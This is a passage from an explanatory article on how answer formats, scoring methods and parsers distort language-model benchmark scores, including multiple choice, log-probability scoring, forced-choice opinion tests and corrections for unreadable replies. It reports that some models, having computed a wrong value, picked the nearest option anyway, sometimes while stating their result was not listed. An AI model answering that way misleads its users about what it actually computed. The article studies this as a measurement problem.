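All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and the ones that followed the letter rule well had little mismatch. The two methods also roughly agreed for most of the eight newer open models in the audit, with a median difference of 2.8 points, but they differed widely for two. The table gives RedSage-Bench results for those two and two others. Its last column averages the results that Berriche and colleagues list for the benchmark's five parts in the standardized run.

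| Model | Written answer, pattern search | Log-probability | Written answer, standardized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 45.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 85.9% | 59.2% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.1% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 25.5% | 26.7% | 84.7% |

Gemma-4 gained 40.9 points from log-probability scoring and Qwen3.6 lost 26.7. Berriche and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general. In the last column, all four models scored between 84% and 88% when they wrote their answers with suitable settings, which suggests that each low score came from a poor match between the model and the method.

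Gemma-4's log-probability score shows that the model could identify the right options even though its written replies were messy. Qwen3.6's log-probability score may be low because the model normally reasons first, and the program read its probabilities before it had done so. On MMLU-CS, Qwen3.6 instead scored higher by log-probability (80.0%) than in writing (57.0%). But its written score in the standardized run was 88.0%, so log-probabilities understated its ability on both benchmarks.

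One method can't reliably be used to check the other, because the two can agree when both are wrong. GPT-OSS's two original scores differ by barely a point, but both are close to what guessing would produce and almost 60 points too low.

The probabilities of words a model is unlikely to write can still contain useful information, which may explain how Gemma-4 did so well when the program compared letters it often failed to write. Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models judge whether their own answers to trivia questions were right. The words "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability, because the models were about to write an option label instead. Yet the relative probabilities of the two words still gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one 86% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Such probabilities aren't always informative, since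 log-probability scoring failed completely under similar conditions in the same researchers' forecasting example.

The two methods therefore measure different things. Scoring the written reply measures how often a model, under particular settings, produces a correct answer that the program can find, so the score also depends on the model's reasoning, refusals and format errors. Log-probability scoring measures how often the correct option is more probable than the others at one point in the text, usually before any reasoning. That may be close to what an evaluator wants to know about a base model, or about a question that needs only recall, but it poorly predicts what someone using a reasoning model would see.

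Some tests use both methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, scored open-weight models by log-probability. It scored closed models by their written answers because their probabilities were not available. Any gap between the two groups therefore combines a difference between models with a difference between scoring methods, and in the audit the difference between methods alone was as large as 40.9 points.

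## What changes when a model must choose among given options?

A list of options gives a model information that the bare question does not. Consider another invented question:

```
Which number x satisfies x³ + x = 30?
A. 1
B. 3
C. 6
D. 9
```

A model has to solve the equation when it isn't given options, but with options it can try each number and find that 3 works, because 27 + 3 = 30. It can also eliminate C and D as far too large, since 6³ is already 216. If it tries to solve the equation and wrongly gets 2.6, it can pick the nearest option, which happens to be right. Otherwise, it can guess, with one chance in four of being correct. These effects are in addition to any preference the model has for a particular letter or position.

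### Correcting for guesses

Only guessing has a standard correction. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. Its expected accuracy *p* is

$$p=s+\frac{1-s}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{p-\frac{1}{k}}{1-\frac{1}{k}}$$

With four options and an accuracy of 70%, *s* is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. Out of 100 questions, the model knew 60 answers and guessed on the other 40, getting 10 right.

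The formula assumes that a model guesses at random among all the options whenever it doesn't know the answer. Another model might know only 40 answers but be able to rule out two wrong options on each of the other 60 questions. On average, it would guess right on 30 of those and also score 70%. The correction would again give 60%, which is 20 points too high because the formula doesn't account for the help that the options provide.

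### The same problems with and without options

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, measured how much seeing answer options helps a model on 670 calculation problems. The problems came from AtmosSci-Bench, an existing multiple-choice test with 67 templates, each filled in with ten sets of numbers. In one run, the model saw four options and answered with a letter. In the other, the researchers hid the options and asked for a short program whose output had to be within 5% of the stored value.

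The table scores computed answers with a looser tolerance of 20%, and its last column subtracts those scores from the corrected letter scores. The letter scores for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B come from AtmosSci-Bench's published results.

| Model | Letter | Letter, corrected for chance | Computed value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
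| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

Strict marking explains little of the difference. Raising the tolerance from 5% to 20% added only 1.9 to 3.4 points to the computed scores, so few of the wrong values were near misses. Luck explains part of the raw difference of 30 to 45 points, and the correction removes that part.

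Faulty stored answers explain more of the difference. Ran and colleagues judged 19 of the 67 templates defective, which affected 190 problems. When they excluded those problems, the difference shrank to 15.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.1 for GPT-5.5 and 26.7 for DeepSeek-V4-flash, the three models they tested in both formats themselves. Their headline range of 12 to 39 points combines results with and without the defective problems, so 12 to 27 is the better estimate.

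The published percentages imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the stored option on about 89% of the defective problems but computed the stored value on only about 17%. A model can evidently find the option the test's makers intended even when a sound calculation doesn't lead to it.

When a model's program gave a badly wrong value, the model often reached the same value in its multiple-choice reply and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its result was not among the options and chose one anyway.

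Some of the remaining difference has other causes. Many problems ask for several quantities, and the program had to get all of them right, while a single correct letter earned full credit. Writing a program also takes programming skill, though this seems to matter mainly for the weakest models. On a separate set of 436 problems, each capable model that Ran and colleagues tested both ways scored within roughly three points whether it wrote a program or worked in prose.

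### Does the best model stay the best?

Answer options can change which model ranks higher because they don't inflate every model's score equally. In the table above, DeepSeek-V4-flash beats GPT-5.5 by eight points on letters but loses by seven on computed values. The order also reverses on the problems without defects.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found no such reversal. They tested six chatbots with web search on questions about that day's BBC reporting, such as the host city of a round of peace talks. To check the effect of format, they asked one day's questions both with five options and without any, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three models judged the free answers. Correcting for five-way guessing lowers the first figure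 to 83.6%, so guessing accounts for about three points of the roughly 16-point gap.

The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever judge graded the answers. The weakest, GPT-4o mini, lost 22 points without options, while Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11. Each chatbot answered at most 150 questions, which is decent evidence that the broad order holds but too few to rank chatbots a point or two apart.

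Because weaker models lose more accuracy when options are removed, multiple-choice tests also make models look closer in ability than they are. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all twelve models did significantly worse on 2,576 medical questions without options, and the small models fell further behind the large ones. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports a related effect of pruning, which removes part of a model so that it takes less computation to run. Pruned models lost on average 5% of the accuracy they could have lost when a program scored their choice among options, and 21% when they had to write an answer without seeing any. Testing a pruned model only with multiple-choice questions would therefore miss most of the damage.

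### Matching free answers to a reference

Multiple choice became popular partly because free answers are hard to grade. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that this reason no longer holds. In answer matching, the tested model is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and a reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. It doesn't have to determine whether the reference answer is true, so its task is easier than grading without a reference.

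To compare methods, they gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest problems from MATH, where a rule-based program can reliably check a free answer. They measured how well each method agreed with that program using Scott's π,

$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where *Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. It has the same form as the correction for guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement.

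| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Most probable option text, options hidden | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the free answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the free answer to the reference | 0.98 |

In 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model got the problem right with options and wrong without them. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement of 0.43 shows that the model often got credit for different problems under the two methods.

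The comparison favors matching by design, because the matcher grades the same free answers as the rule-based program, while the multiple-choice score comes from a separate reply. The 0.26 therefore means that choosing an answer to a problem is a poor predictor of being able to produce one, not that anyone misgraded the letters.

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, matching also agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points when the options were removed, and the best model reached only 60%. Several of the 17 models changed rank. Chat models such as GPT-4o mini tended to rise, while some open-weight models, such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, fell. The ranking of the six news chatbots did not change, perhaps because there were fewer of them and their scores were further apart.

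Matching was also no more expensive than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they saw options. They often solved the problem first, then started again if their answer wasn't listed. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

### Answering without the question

A model may be able to pick the right answer from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to do this without seeing any questions. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, which may differ from the right ones in ways a classifier can learn. These results show that the options contain usable cues, but not that a model under test relies on them when it can also read the question.

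*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines what models do with such cues. Balepur and colleagues gave twelve models only the answer options, without the questions, from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA, and told them to use any strategy necessary. All scored well above guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason helped in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, fewer than when the models also saw the question.

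The researchers then read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC and sorted the strategies:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Noticing that one option is a true statement about living things |
| Eliminating options | Rejecting a food chain in which spiders eat grass |
| Finding a pattern | Noticing that three options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Concluding that it must ask how to get reliable results |
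| Using a shallow cue | Picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

Only the last of these needs no knowledge of science. Shallow cues were also more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then chose correctly and 9% if it chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that choosing correctly without seeing the question doesn't always indicate a flaw in the model or the test.

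Reconstructing a question from four possible answers takes real knowledge, but it may not be the skill the test is supposed to measure. Producing the answer unaided also takes knowledge, and a model may be able to do one and not the other. The reasoning traces are also only limited evidence of how a model reached its choice. They passed three checks, including whether they mentioned cues that the researchers had planted. But the models may have seen some of the questions in training, even though none of their guesses matched an original word for word.

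Some of these cues are easy to remove. One question asked what could best demonstrate a heat-releasing reaction, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this shortcut no longer identified the answer.

Screening questions with a model is less dependable. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested 400 Ukrainian legal questions that had passed such a screen. Given only the options, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 still differed by 18 points, while rewording the prompt in five ways changed any one model's score by at most about six points. A question that one model can't answer from the options alone may therefore be easy for another.

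### Questions with no right answer

Options have a different effect in tests of values and political opinions, where there is no right answer for them to give away. The best-known example is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". People answer on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and they cannot choose a neutral option, say "it depends" or refuse to answer.

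Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found twelve earlier papers that used the Political Compass Test on language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models of the time with prompts that listed the answers but didn't require the model to pick one. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never picked an answer, and even the model that did so most often failed to pick one for about a quarter of the statements.

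Of 100 replies that did not pick an option, 95 stressed that the model could not have an opinion, 63 argued both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals. A balanced reply to an opinion question may be exactly what the model would tell a user, and a rule that excludes it removes part of what the test is meant to measure. Failing to give a letter for the kidney question, by contrast, is a format error.

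A little arithmetic shows what forcing can do. Let *a* be the share of statements a model would agree with if it were free to stay neutral, *n* the share on which it would stay neutral, and *q* the share of those neutral cases in which it agrees when forced. The test then reports

$$\text{agreement}=a+n\,q$$

Suppose a model would agree with 10% of the statements, disagree with 10% and stay neutral on 80%. If it has to agree or disagree with every statement, and it agrees with 70% of those it would have stayed neutral on, the test will show 66% agreement. Those statements account for 56 of the 66 percentage points.

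Models often give neutral answers when the format allows them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked about their preferences, and each model did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left-leaning bias reported in many studies may come from the forced-choice format, because the instruction-tuned model it tested gave balanced replies to all 84 of its open-ended prompts.

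Other results suggest that forced answers are not arbitrary. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a neutral option to tests of social bias and found that the models' preferences rarely shifted by more than five percentage points. When the models took a side, it was mostly the same one as before. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared forced answers about geopolitics with answers given after free reasoning. The direction agreed for six of seven models, and the seventh was close to neutral both times. But these models still ended with "A" or "B" at least 97% of the time, so the comparison tests the effect of reasoning more than the freedom not to choose. A forced choice may well show which way a model leans but greatly exaggerate how often it would take a side.

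### Does a forced choice create opinions or hide them?

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values, report that studies disagree even about the direction of the effect of fixed options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) randomized the order and letters of survey options. After adjusting for models' preferences for particular positions and letters, it found that their answers moved closer to uniformly random, which suggests that the format had created much of the apparent opinion. Kabir and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' alignment with particular cultures became stronger without fixed options, as if the format had obscured it.

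Two other studies in the review also differ in their findings. The *CDEval* paper (2023), which introduced a test with two options per question, checked six free-text answers from GPT-4 and found that five favored neither side. Six answers are very few, but they fit the later evidence on neutrality. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used a set of 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. Consistency was lower on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

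That difference may help reconcile the findings of Moore and colleagues with those of Röttger and colleagues, who used mostly controversial statements. Röttger and colleagues also had two models write blog posts and opinion pieces about the statements. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. These prompts still demanded a clear stance, so the change came from the open-ended task, not from permission to stay neutral.

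No statement moved from disagreement to agreement, which suggests a general habit of agreeing when given options or disagreeing when answering in prose. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found a similar habit in models voting on Swiss referendum proposals. Grok and Mistral voted no about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like a tendency to reject change than an ideology.

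Defenders of the Political Compass Test accept that it simplifies. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it because it makes large comparisons practical, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. However, this agreement is weak support for the test if all the questionnaires force a choice. Didenko and colleagues cite one study, STONIC, that compared models' questionnaire answers with what the same models wrote about concrete situations. The median rank correlation between the two was 0.04, or practically none.

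In *GYROval*, models must choose between two defensible actions in each of 224 scenarios. The ranking of its twenty models was more stable than chance when the researchers changed the topic, the language, the randomness of the replies or the model's role, for example from adviser to agent. But average scores shifted by more than a fifth of the scale between some topics and roles. The options always appeared in the same order, and the value being counted came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could locate it. A model that simply preferred the second option would therefore also get a stable score, so the stable ranking doesn't show that the test measures values.

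### When is choosing the right task?

A test should offer answer options if the model will also be given them in actual use. A model that sorts documents into sixteen categories or picks one of ten software tools chooses from a list, so testing it with free answers would be less realistic. But someone who asks for the concentration of a pollutant doesn't supply a list of options, so a multiple-choice score overstates how often the model will give that person the right number.

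Deleting the options is not always a fair alternative. "Which of the following best describes inflation?" has no single answer without the list. Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that people judged to have one correct answer and to be specific enough to answer without the options. This removed more than half of the questions, and the rest leaned toward science and mathematics. News questions can also lack a single answer. A BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English-language sources gave 10–12%, so a chatbot asked for the percentage could be marked wrong for accurately reporting a different source.

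A test can also keep the options but make them less helpful. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) puts the right and wrong options for many questions into one shared pool, removes some of the right ones, and lets the model answer "none". This measures how often a model picks an answer when the right one is missing, as happened when models matched a wrong value to the nearest option.

A forced choice is a suitable test of opinions for a system that will have to act one way or the other, such as an agent deciding on a user's behalf. Even then, the result may apply only to that role, since one model in *GYROval* moved by half the scale between its two most different roles. To learn instead what a model writes when someone asks for help with an essay on taxes, Röttger and colleagues recommend having it write such essays.

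## How can a test separate ability from format compliance?

Whether a format rule distorts a score depends on the claim the score is meant to support. OpenAI's 2026 advice to outside evaluators recommends matching the test to that claim. To show that a model can do something, evaluators should use the strongest credible set-up a capable user would reasonably choose. To show that one model does better than another, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. To show that a safeguard works, they should test it against the strongest attack a realistic opponent could mount.

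OpenAI's advice is mainly about agents, which work through long tasks with tools, but it also covers format rules because it counts prompts and output checks as part of the set-up. Elicitation means setting up a test so that the model shows the ability it has, and OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. Such a failure matters most when someone takes a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

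Equal conditions are hard to define because, even when every model gets the same prompt, the choice of prompt can change their ranking. In Lim and Lim's results, switching the answer labels from letters to numerals reversed the order of two Llama models. OpenAI also accepts a fixed set of standard set-ups, chosen in advance. For a multiple-choice test, that could mean running every model with both letters and numerals, and deciding beforehand how to combine the two scores.

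*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators always judge outputs by the same criteria, but that how strictly they standardize prompts should depend on what they want to learn. Using the same criteria doesn't have to mean using the same text pattern, because exact match can accept one model's answer and reject the same answer from another model that formats it differently.

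### When the format is part of the job

Format compliance belongs in the score if another program will process the model's reply, because a right answer is useless if the program can't read it. Most knowledge tests aren't meant to measure compliance. Berriche and colleagues checked their eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that none set out to measure it.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much test results depend on the parser, the program that reads the model's replies. The benchmark tests whether a model knows when to act on a request, when to ask a question first, and when to propose relaxing an impossible constraint. In one part, Gemini 3.1 Pro put its JSON inside code fences, the markers that set off a block of code, in 501 of 540 first replies. The parser accepted only bare JSON and rejected all 501. In the main test, the parser allowed fences and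 could read all 4,320 of the model's replies.

A company that uses the strict parser needs to know about the 501 rejections. But an engineer could remove the fences with a line or two of code, so a test of usefulness in software should use the parser the product would use.

A test's prompt also has to specify the format that the test checks. GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to relax a constraint on all 720 tasks that called for it, but every reply failed the full check because it omitted a required field or left it empty. The prompt had not consistently specified that field, so the score of zero is weak evidence about the model.

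When Li and colleagues spelled out the required JSON, the share of 1,080 tasks that GPT-6 Astra decided correctly rose from 86.2% to 99.2%. Only one of its earlier replies had been unreadable, so better extraction could not have produced this gain. Describing the output clearly seems to have helped the model work out what to do. A test like this needs one score for whether the decision is correct and another for whether the reply is usable, but even the decision score depends on how well the prompt explains the format.

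### What the remedies cost

If compliance is not part of the ability under test, evaluators can reduce its influence in several ways.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Cost or new risk |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model reason, then state a marked answer | Wrong answers caused by a ban on reasoning | More tokens, and some replies may hit the length limit |
| Ask for the format in a second pass | Losses from solving a problem inside a strict format | About twice as many tokens, and the answer may change |
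| Extract answers with a fixed judge model | Right answers in an unexpected form | A charge for each reply, and the judge's own errors |
| Try several wordings | A low score caused by one unsuitable prompt | More runs, and questions set aside for choosing the prompt |
| Repeat runs | Random variation | A full run for each repeat |
| Give base models worked examples | Confusion about the task or the format | Longer prompts, and possible bias from the examples |

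The first remedy is the best default for a model without a thinking phase. Lambert reproduces the prompt that the Tülu 3 team used for MMLU, which calls for concise reasoning and a final sentence of the form "Therefore, the answer is (ANSWER_LETTER)". The prompt also explains that the placeholder stands for an option letter and repeats the rule after the question. Explaining the placeholder guards against an error from the cybersecurity audit, where one model copied a placeholder instead of replacing it.

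Repeating a rule can also backfire. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested seven ways of marking the final answer, such as bold type or double brackets. Stating the rule three times made ChatGPT follow most of these formats more often, but when the format used a placeholder, the model often mixed up which of the repeated placeholders to fill in.

In the results described in an earlier section, a second pass recovered most of the accuracy that models lost to JSON and similar formats, though it sometimes seemed to correct the answer as well. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), a paper on scoring reasoning models, uses a second pass to obtain the final answer from a long reply. In its example of why this can be necessary, one extraction rule took an answer from the middle of the model's thinking, another found the text of an option where it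 needed the letter, and a more flexible rule found the final answer. Evaluators who use a second pass should keep the first reply to check whether the answer changed.

A judge model is easier to trust if someone has checked its verdicts against human ones. For *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, an annotator marked 1,200 replies from three models on four benchmarks. The developers compared those marks with the results from text patterns and from a judge model, and cited the comparison as their reason for using the judge.

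Calling the judge only when patterns fail takes less computation. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of early literacy, first tries six text patterns on each multiple-choice reply. A judge reads only the replies that match none of them, and the results record which method scored each reply. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reduces computation further by giving its fallback judge only the end of the reply.

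Because the judge gets only the replies in which the patterns found no letter, these savings leave misread replies uncorrected. In "A kidney does this", for example, a pattern could mistake the article "A" for an answer choice. To estimate how often this happens, evaluators could send the judge a random sample of the replies that the patterns handled.

Judge models can break format rules too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 verdicts from seven judge models, and 5.8% were unreadable. For the smallest judge, the figure was 23%. A judge's error rate changed by at most 6.1 percentage points depending on whether unreadable verdicts were counted as approvals, counted as rejections or left out, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven judges. Since judges also differ in how they grade, a comparison should use the same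 judge, prompt and settings for every model.

Trying several wordings mainly protects against a disastrous one. Lambert cites evidence that a format mismatch can take a model from 60% to nearly zero, and adds that a prompt can lower a score far more easily than it can raise it. But if evaluators try many wordings and report the best result, luck will inflate the score. Suppose ten wordings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each gets a run on 200 questions. The standard error of each score is

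$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{200}}\approx 3.2\text{ percentage points}$$

and the best of ten independent scores would be about 5 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller when all ten wordings share the same questions, because their errors partly coincide.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends choosing prompts using questions that don't count toward the final score. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. On a 1,000-question benchmark, that leaves 200 to 300 for scoring, which raises the margin of error at 70% accuracy from under 3 percentage points to between 5 and 6. The network says the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, so a large benchmark can reserve a larger share for the final test.

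Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of run-to-run variation on scores, but it doesn't correct a format error that a model makes in every run. During work on Olmo 3, developers ran the same tests three times on 14 models. Lambert reports that the standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA but only 0.22 on MMLU. Averaging four runs would halve those figures.

Worked examples improve compliance in tuned models as well as base models. In tests by Do and colleagues, ChatGPT followed the seven marking rules 73.0% of the time on average with no examples, 79.2% with one, and 85.3% with five. Examples are usually worth including for base models, while for tuned models they make more sense as a check on a suspiciously low score. Do and colleagues also trained ChatGPT on 6,500 formatted answers, and it then complied 99.6% of the time, but testing the retrained model doesn't measure the original.

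### Adjusting the score for compliance

Evaluators can also keep the test unchanged and try to correct its score. Do and colleagues propose a formula for this and tested it with 15 formats, eight tasks and four models. Those models are now old, but the formula applies to any model.

Let *n* be the number of questions, *yᵢ* the stored answer to question *i*, and *ŷᵢ* the model's reply. *F*(*ŷᵢ*) is 1 if the reply has the required format and 0 if not. *E* scores an answer, for instance 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and Ext is the program that extracts the answer from a reply. Do and colleagues define a compliance rate, FI, and a strict score, SysE:

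$$\text{FI}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(\hat y_i)\qquad\text{SysE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E\bigl(y_i,\text{Ext}(\hat y_i)\bigr)\,F(\hat y_i)$$

What they want to know is TrueE, the score the same replies would get from a perfect extractor that could find the answer in any form. Since no such extractor exists, they estimate it by dividing the strict score by the compliance rate:

$$\text{EstTrueE}=\text{SysE}\times\frac{100}{\text{FI}}$$

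If 200 of 1,000 replies comply and 120 of those are correct, the strict score is 12% and the adjusted score is 60%. When the compliant replies are exactly the readable ones, the adjusted score equals the first section's accuracy among valid replies.

To measure how much a model's performance depends on format, Do and colleagues take the variance of the adjusted scores over *k* formats:

$$\text{BiasF}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl(\text{EstTrueE}_j-\overline{\text{EstTrueE}}\bigr)^2$$

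A variance of zero means the adjusted score is the same in every format. For two formats, the variance is the square of half the difference between their scores. The table gives ChatGPT's MMLU results when it had to answer without explanation, using either the option's letter or the option's text.

| | Letter | Option text |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the required format | 96.56% | 23.17% |
| Strict score | 66.20% | 12.71% |
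| Adjusted score | 68.55% | 54.85% |

The adjustment shrinks the gap from 53.5 points to 13.7, which gives a variance of about 47 squared percentage points. By this measure, most of the original gap came from broken format rules and the rest from worse answers.

That conclusion relies on a strong assumption. In their proof, Do and colleagues treat the compliant replies as a random sample of all replies. Let *f* be the share of replies that comply, *a*₁ the accuracy among them, and *a*₀ the accuracy of the content of the others. The true score is *f a*₁ + (1 − *f*)*a*₀, while the adjusted score is *a*₁, so the error is

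$$a_1-\bigl[f a_1+(1-f)a_0\bigr]=(1-f)(a_1-a_0)$$

The error in the adjusted score disappears only if every reply complies or if compliant and non-compliant replies are equally accurate. For ChatGPT's option-text replies, the non-compliant share, 1 − *f*, is about 0.77. If 30% of those non-compliant replies were right, the true score would be 35.8%, and the adjusted score would be 19 points too high.

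Adding questions doesn't remove this error. Do and colleagues also give a condition for a reliable estimate, based on a 5-point margin of error, but it covers only random sampling error. On a test with 10,000 questions, an estimate could meet the condition even if fewer than 4% of the replies complied, because about 370 compliant replies are enough for a 5-point margin. Those replies could come mostly from easy questions.

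Real results show errors in both directions. Llama 3.1 70B followed the letter rule about three times as often when it had the right answer as when it had a wrong one, which made its accuracy among valid replies far too high. In the cybersecurity audit, accuracy among valid replies was usually a better guide than the strict score. The adjustment is reasonable when nearly all replies comply, but then it hardly changes the score. Any large change depends heavily on an assumption that can't be tested from the score.

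BiasF has the same weakness. If a model complies mostly on easy questions in one format and on all questions in another, its adjusted scores will differ even if the format never changes an answer. Training ChatGPT on formatted answers reduced the variance across the seven marking rules from 235.33 to 0.71, but compliance also rose to nearly 100%, so some of that drop may have come from removing the selection error rather than from making the model's answers less sensitive to format.

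### Bounds instead of an estimate

Evaluators can avoid the assumption by reporting a range, like the ones for models P and Q in the first section. Suppose that a model answers *N* questions, that *c* replies are readable and correct, and that *u* are unreadable. If the program scores the readable replies correctly, the share of replies with the right content must satisfy

$$\frac{c}{N}\;\le\;\text{content accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{c+u}{N}$$

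The content accuracy of ChatGPT's option-text replies could have been anywhere from 12.7% to 89.5%, so the adjusted score of 54.85% looks much more precise than it is.

Consider three invented models that answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model R | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (*c*) | 780 | 690 | 720 |
| Unreadable (*u*) | 40 | 60 | 150 |
| Readable but wrong | 180 | 250 | 130 |
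| Accuracy among valid replies | 81.3% | 73.4% | 84.7% |
| Range for content accuracy | 78.0–82.0% | 69.0–75.0% | 72.0–87.0% |

R beats S on these questions whatever the unreadable replies contain, because R's worst case of 780 is above S's best case of 750. In general, one model is certain to rank above another if its *c* is larger than the other's *c* + *u*.

The table doesn't show whether R or T ranks higher because their ranges overlap, but someone could check T's 150 unreadable replies by hand in an afternoon. T ranks below R if fewer than 60 of those replies are right, which puts its total under 780, and above R if more than 100 are right, which puts its total over 820. If the number is between 60 and 100, they would also need to check R's 40 unreadable replies.

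R's lead over S is certain only for these 1,000 questions, because these ranges are not confidence intervals. In the worst case for R, the lead is 3 points. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 3.7 points, so a new set of similar questions could reverse that lead.

Li and colleagues report a range of possible accuracies for GPT-OSS-120B, which made 7,211 correct decisions on 8,640 tasks and ran out of tokens before answering 185. Its accuracy was 83.46% with the missing replies counted as wrong, 85.29% with them left out, and 85.60% with them all counted as correct. They warn against treating 85.29% as an unbiased estimate, because 149 of the 185 missing replies came from the largest of three task sizes. The range widened from 2.1 points to 3.3 under a stricter score that required the right decision on both tasks in a pair,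 since one missing reply can leave the result for the whole pair unknown.

The same method works for differences between test conditions. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's judgments, had 5,965 unreadable replies out of 84,088. The share differed between conditions by more than chance would explain, so leaving those replies out could have biased the result. *AMEL* therefore recalculated its main effect under two extreme assumptions about the missing replies. Neither assumption is plausible, but an effect that remains under both can't be due to the missing replies.

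The bounds cover only what the model wrote under one prompt. If a ban on reasoning led the model to give a wrong but readable answer, that answer counts as wrong at both ends of the range. Testers need another run with a looser format to find out whether the model could have done better.

### What should a report state?

*JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* instead leaves out multiple-choice replies that neither its patterns nor its judge can resolve. Either policy is acceptable if the report says how many such replies there were, because readers can then calculate the other score and the bounds.

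A test should also count unreadable replies separately from readable replies that decline to answer. When *JMed48k* removed the images from some questions, GPT-5 models sometimes returned correctly formatted JSON with an empty answer and a note that the figure was missing.

Readers can check how far format has affected a score if the report states:

- The exact prompt, including the chat template and any worked examples, with the model version, token limit and software that ran the model. Lambert describes three software bugs that kept the success rate of Kimi K2's tool calls below 20%. After developers fixed them, the same model reached 99.9%.
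- The extraction rule, as code that others can run. For a judge model, this means its name, version, prompt and settings.
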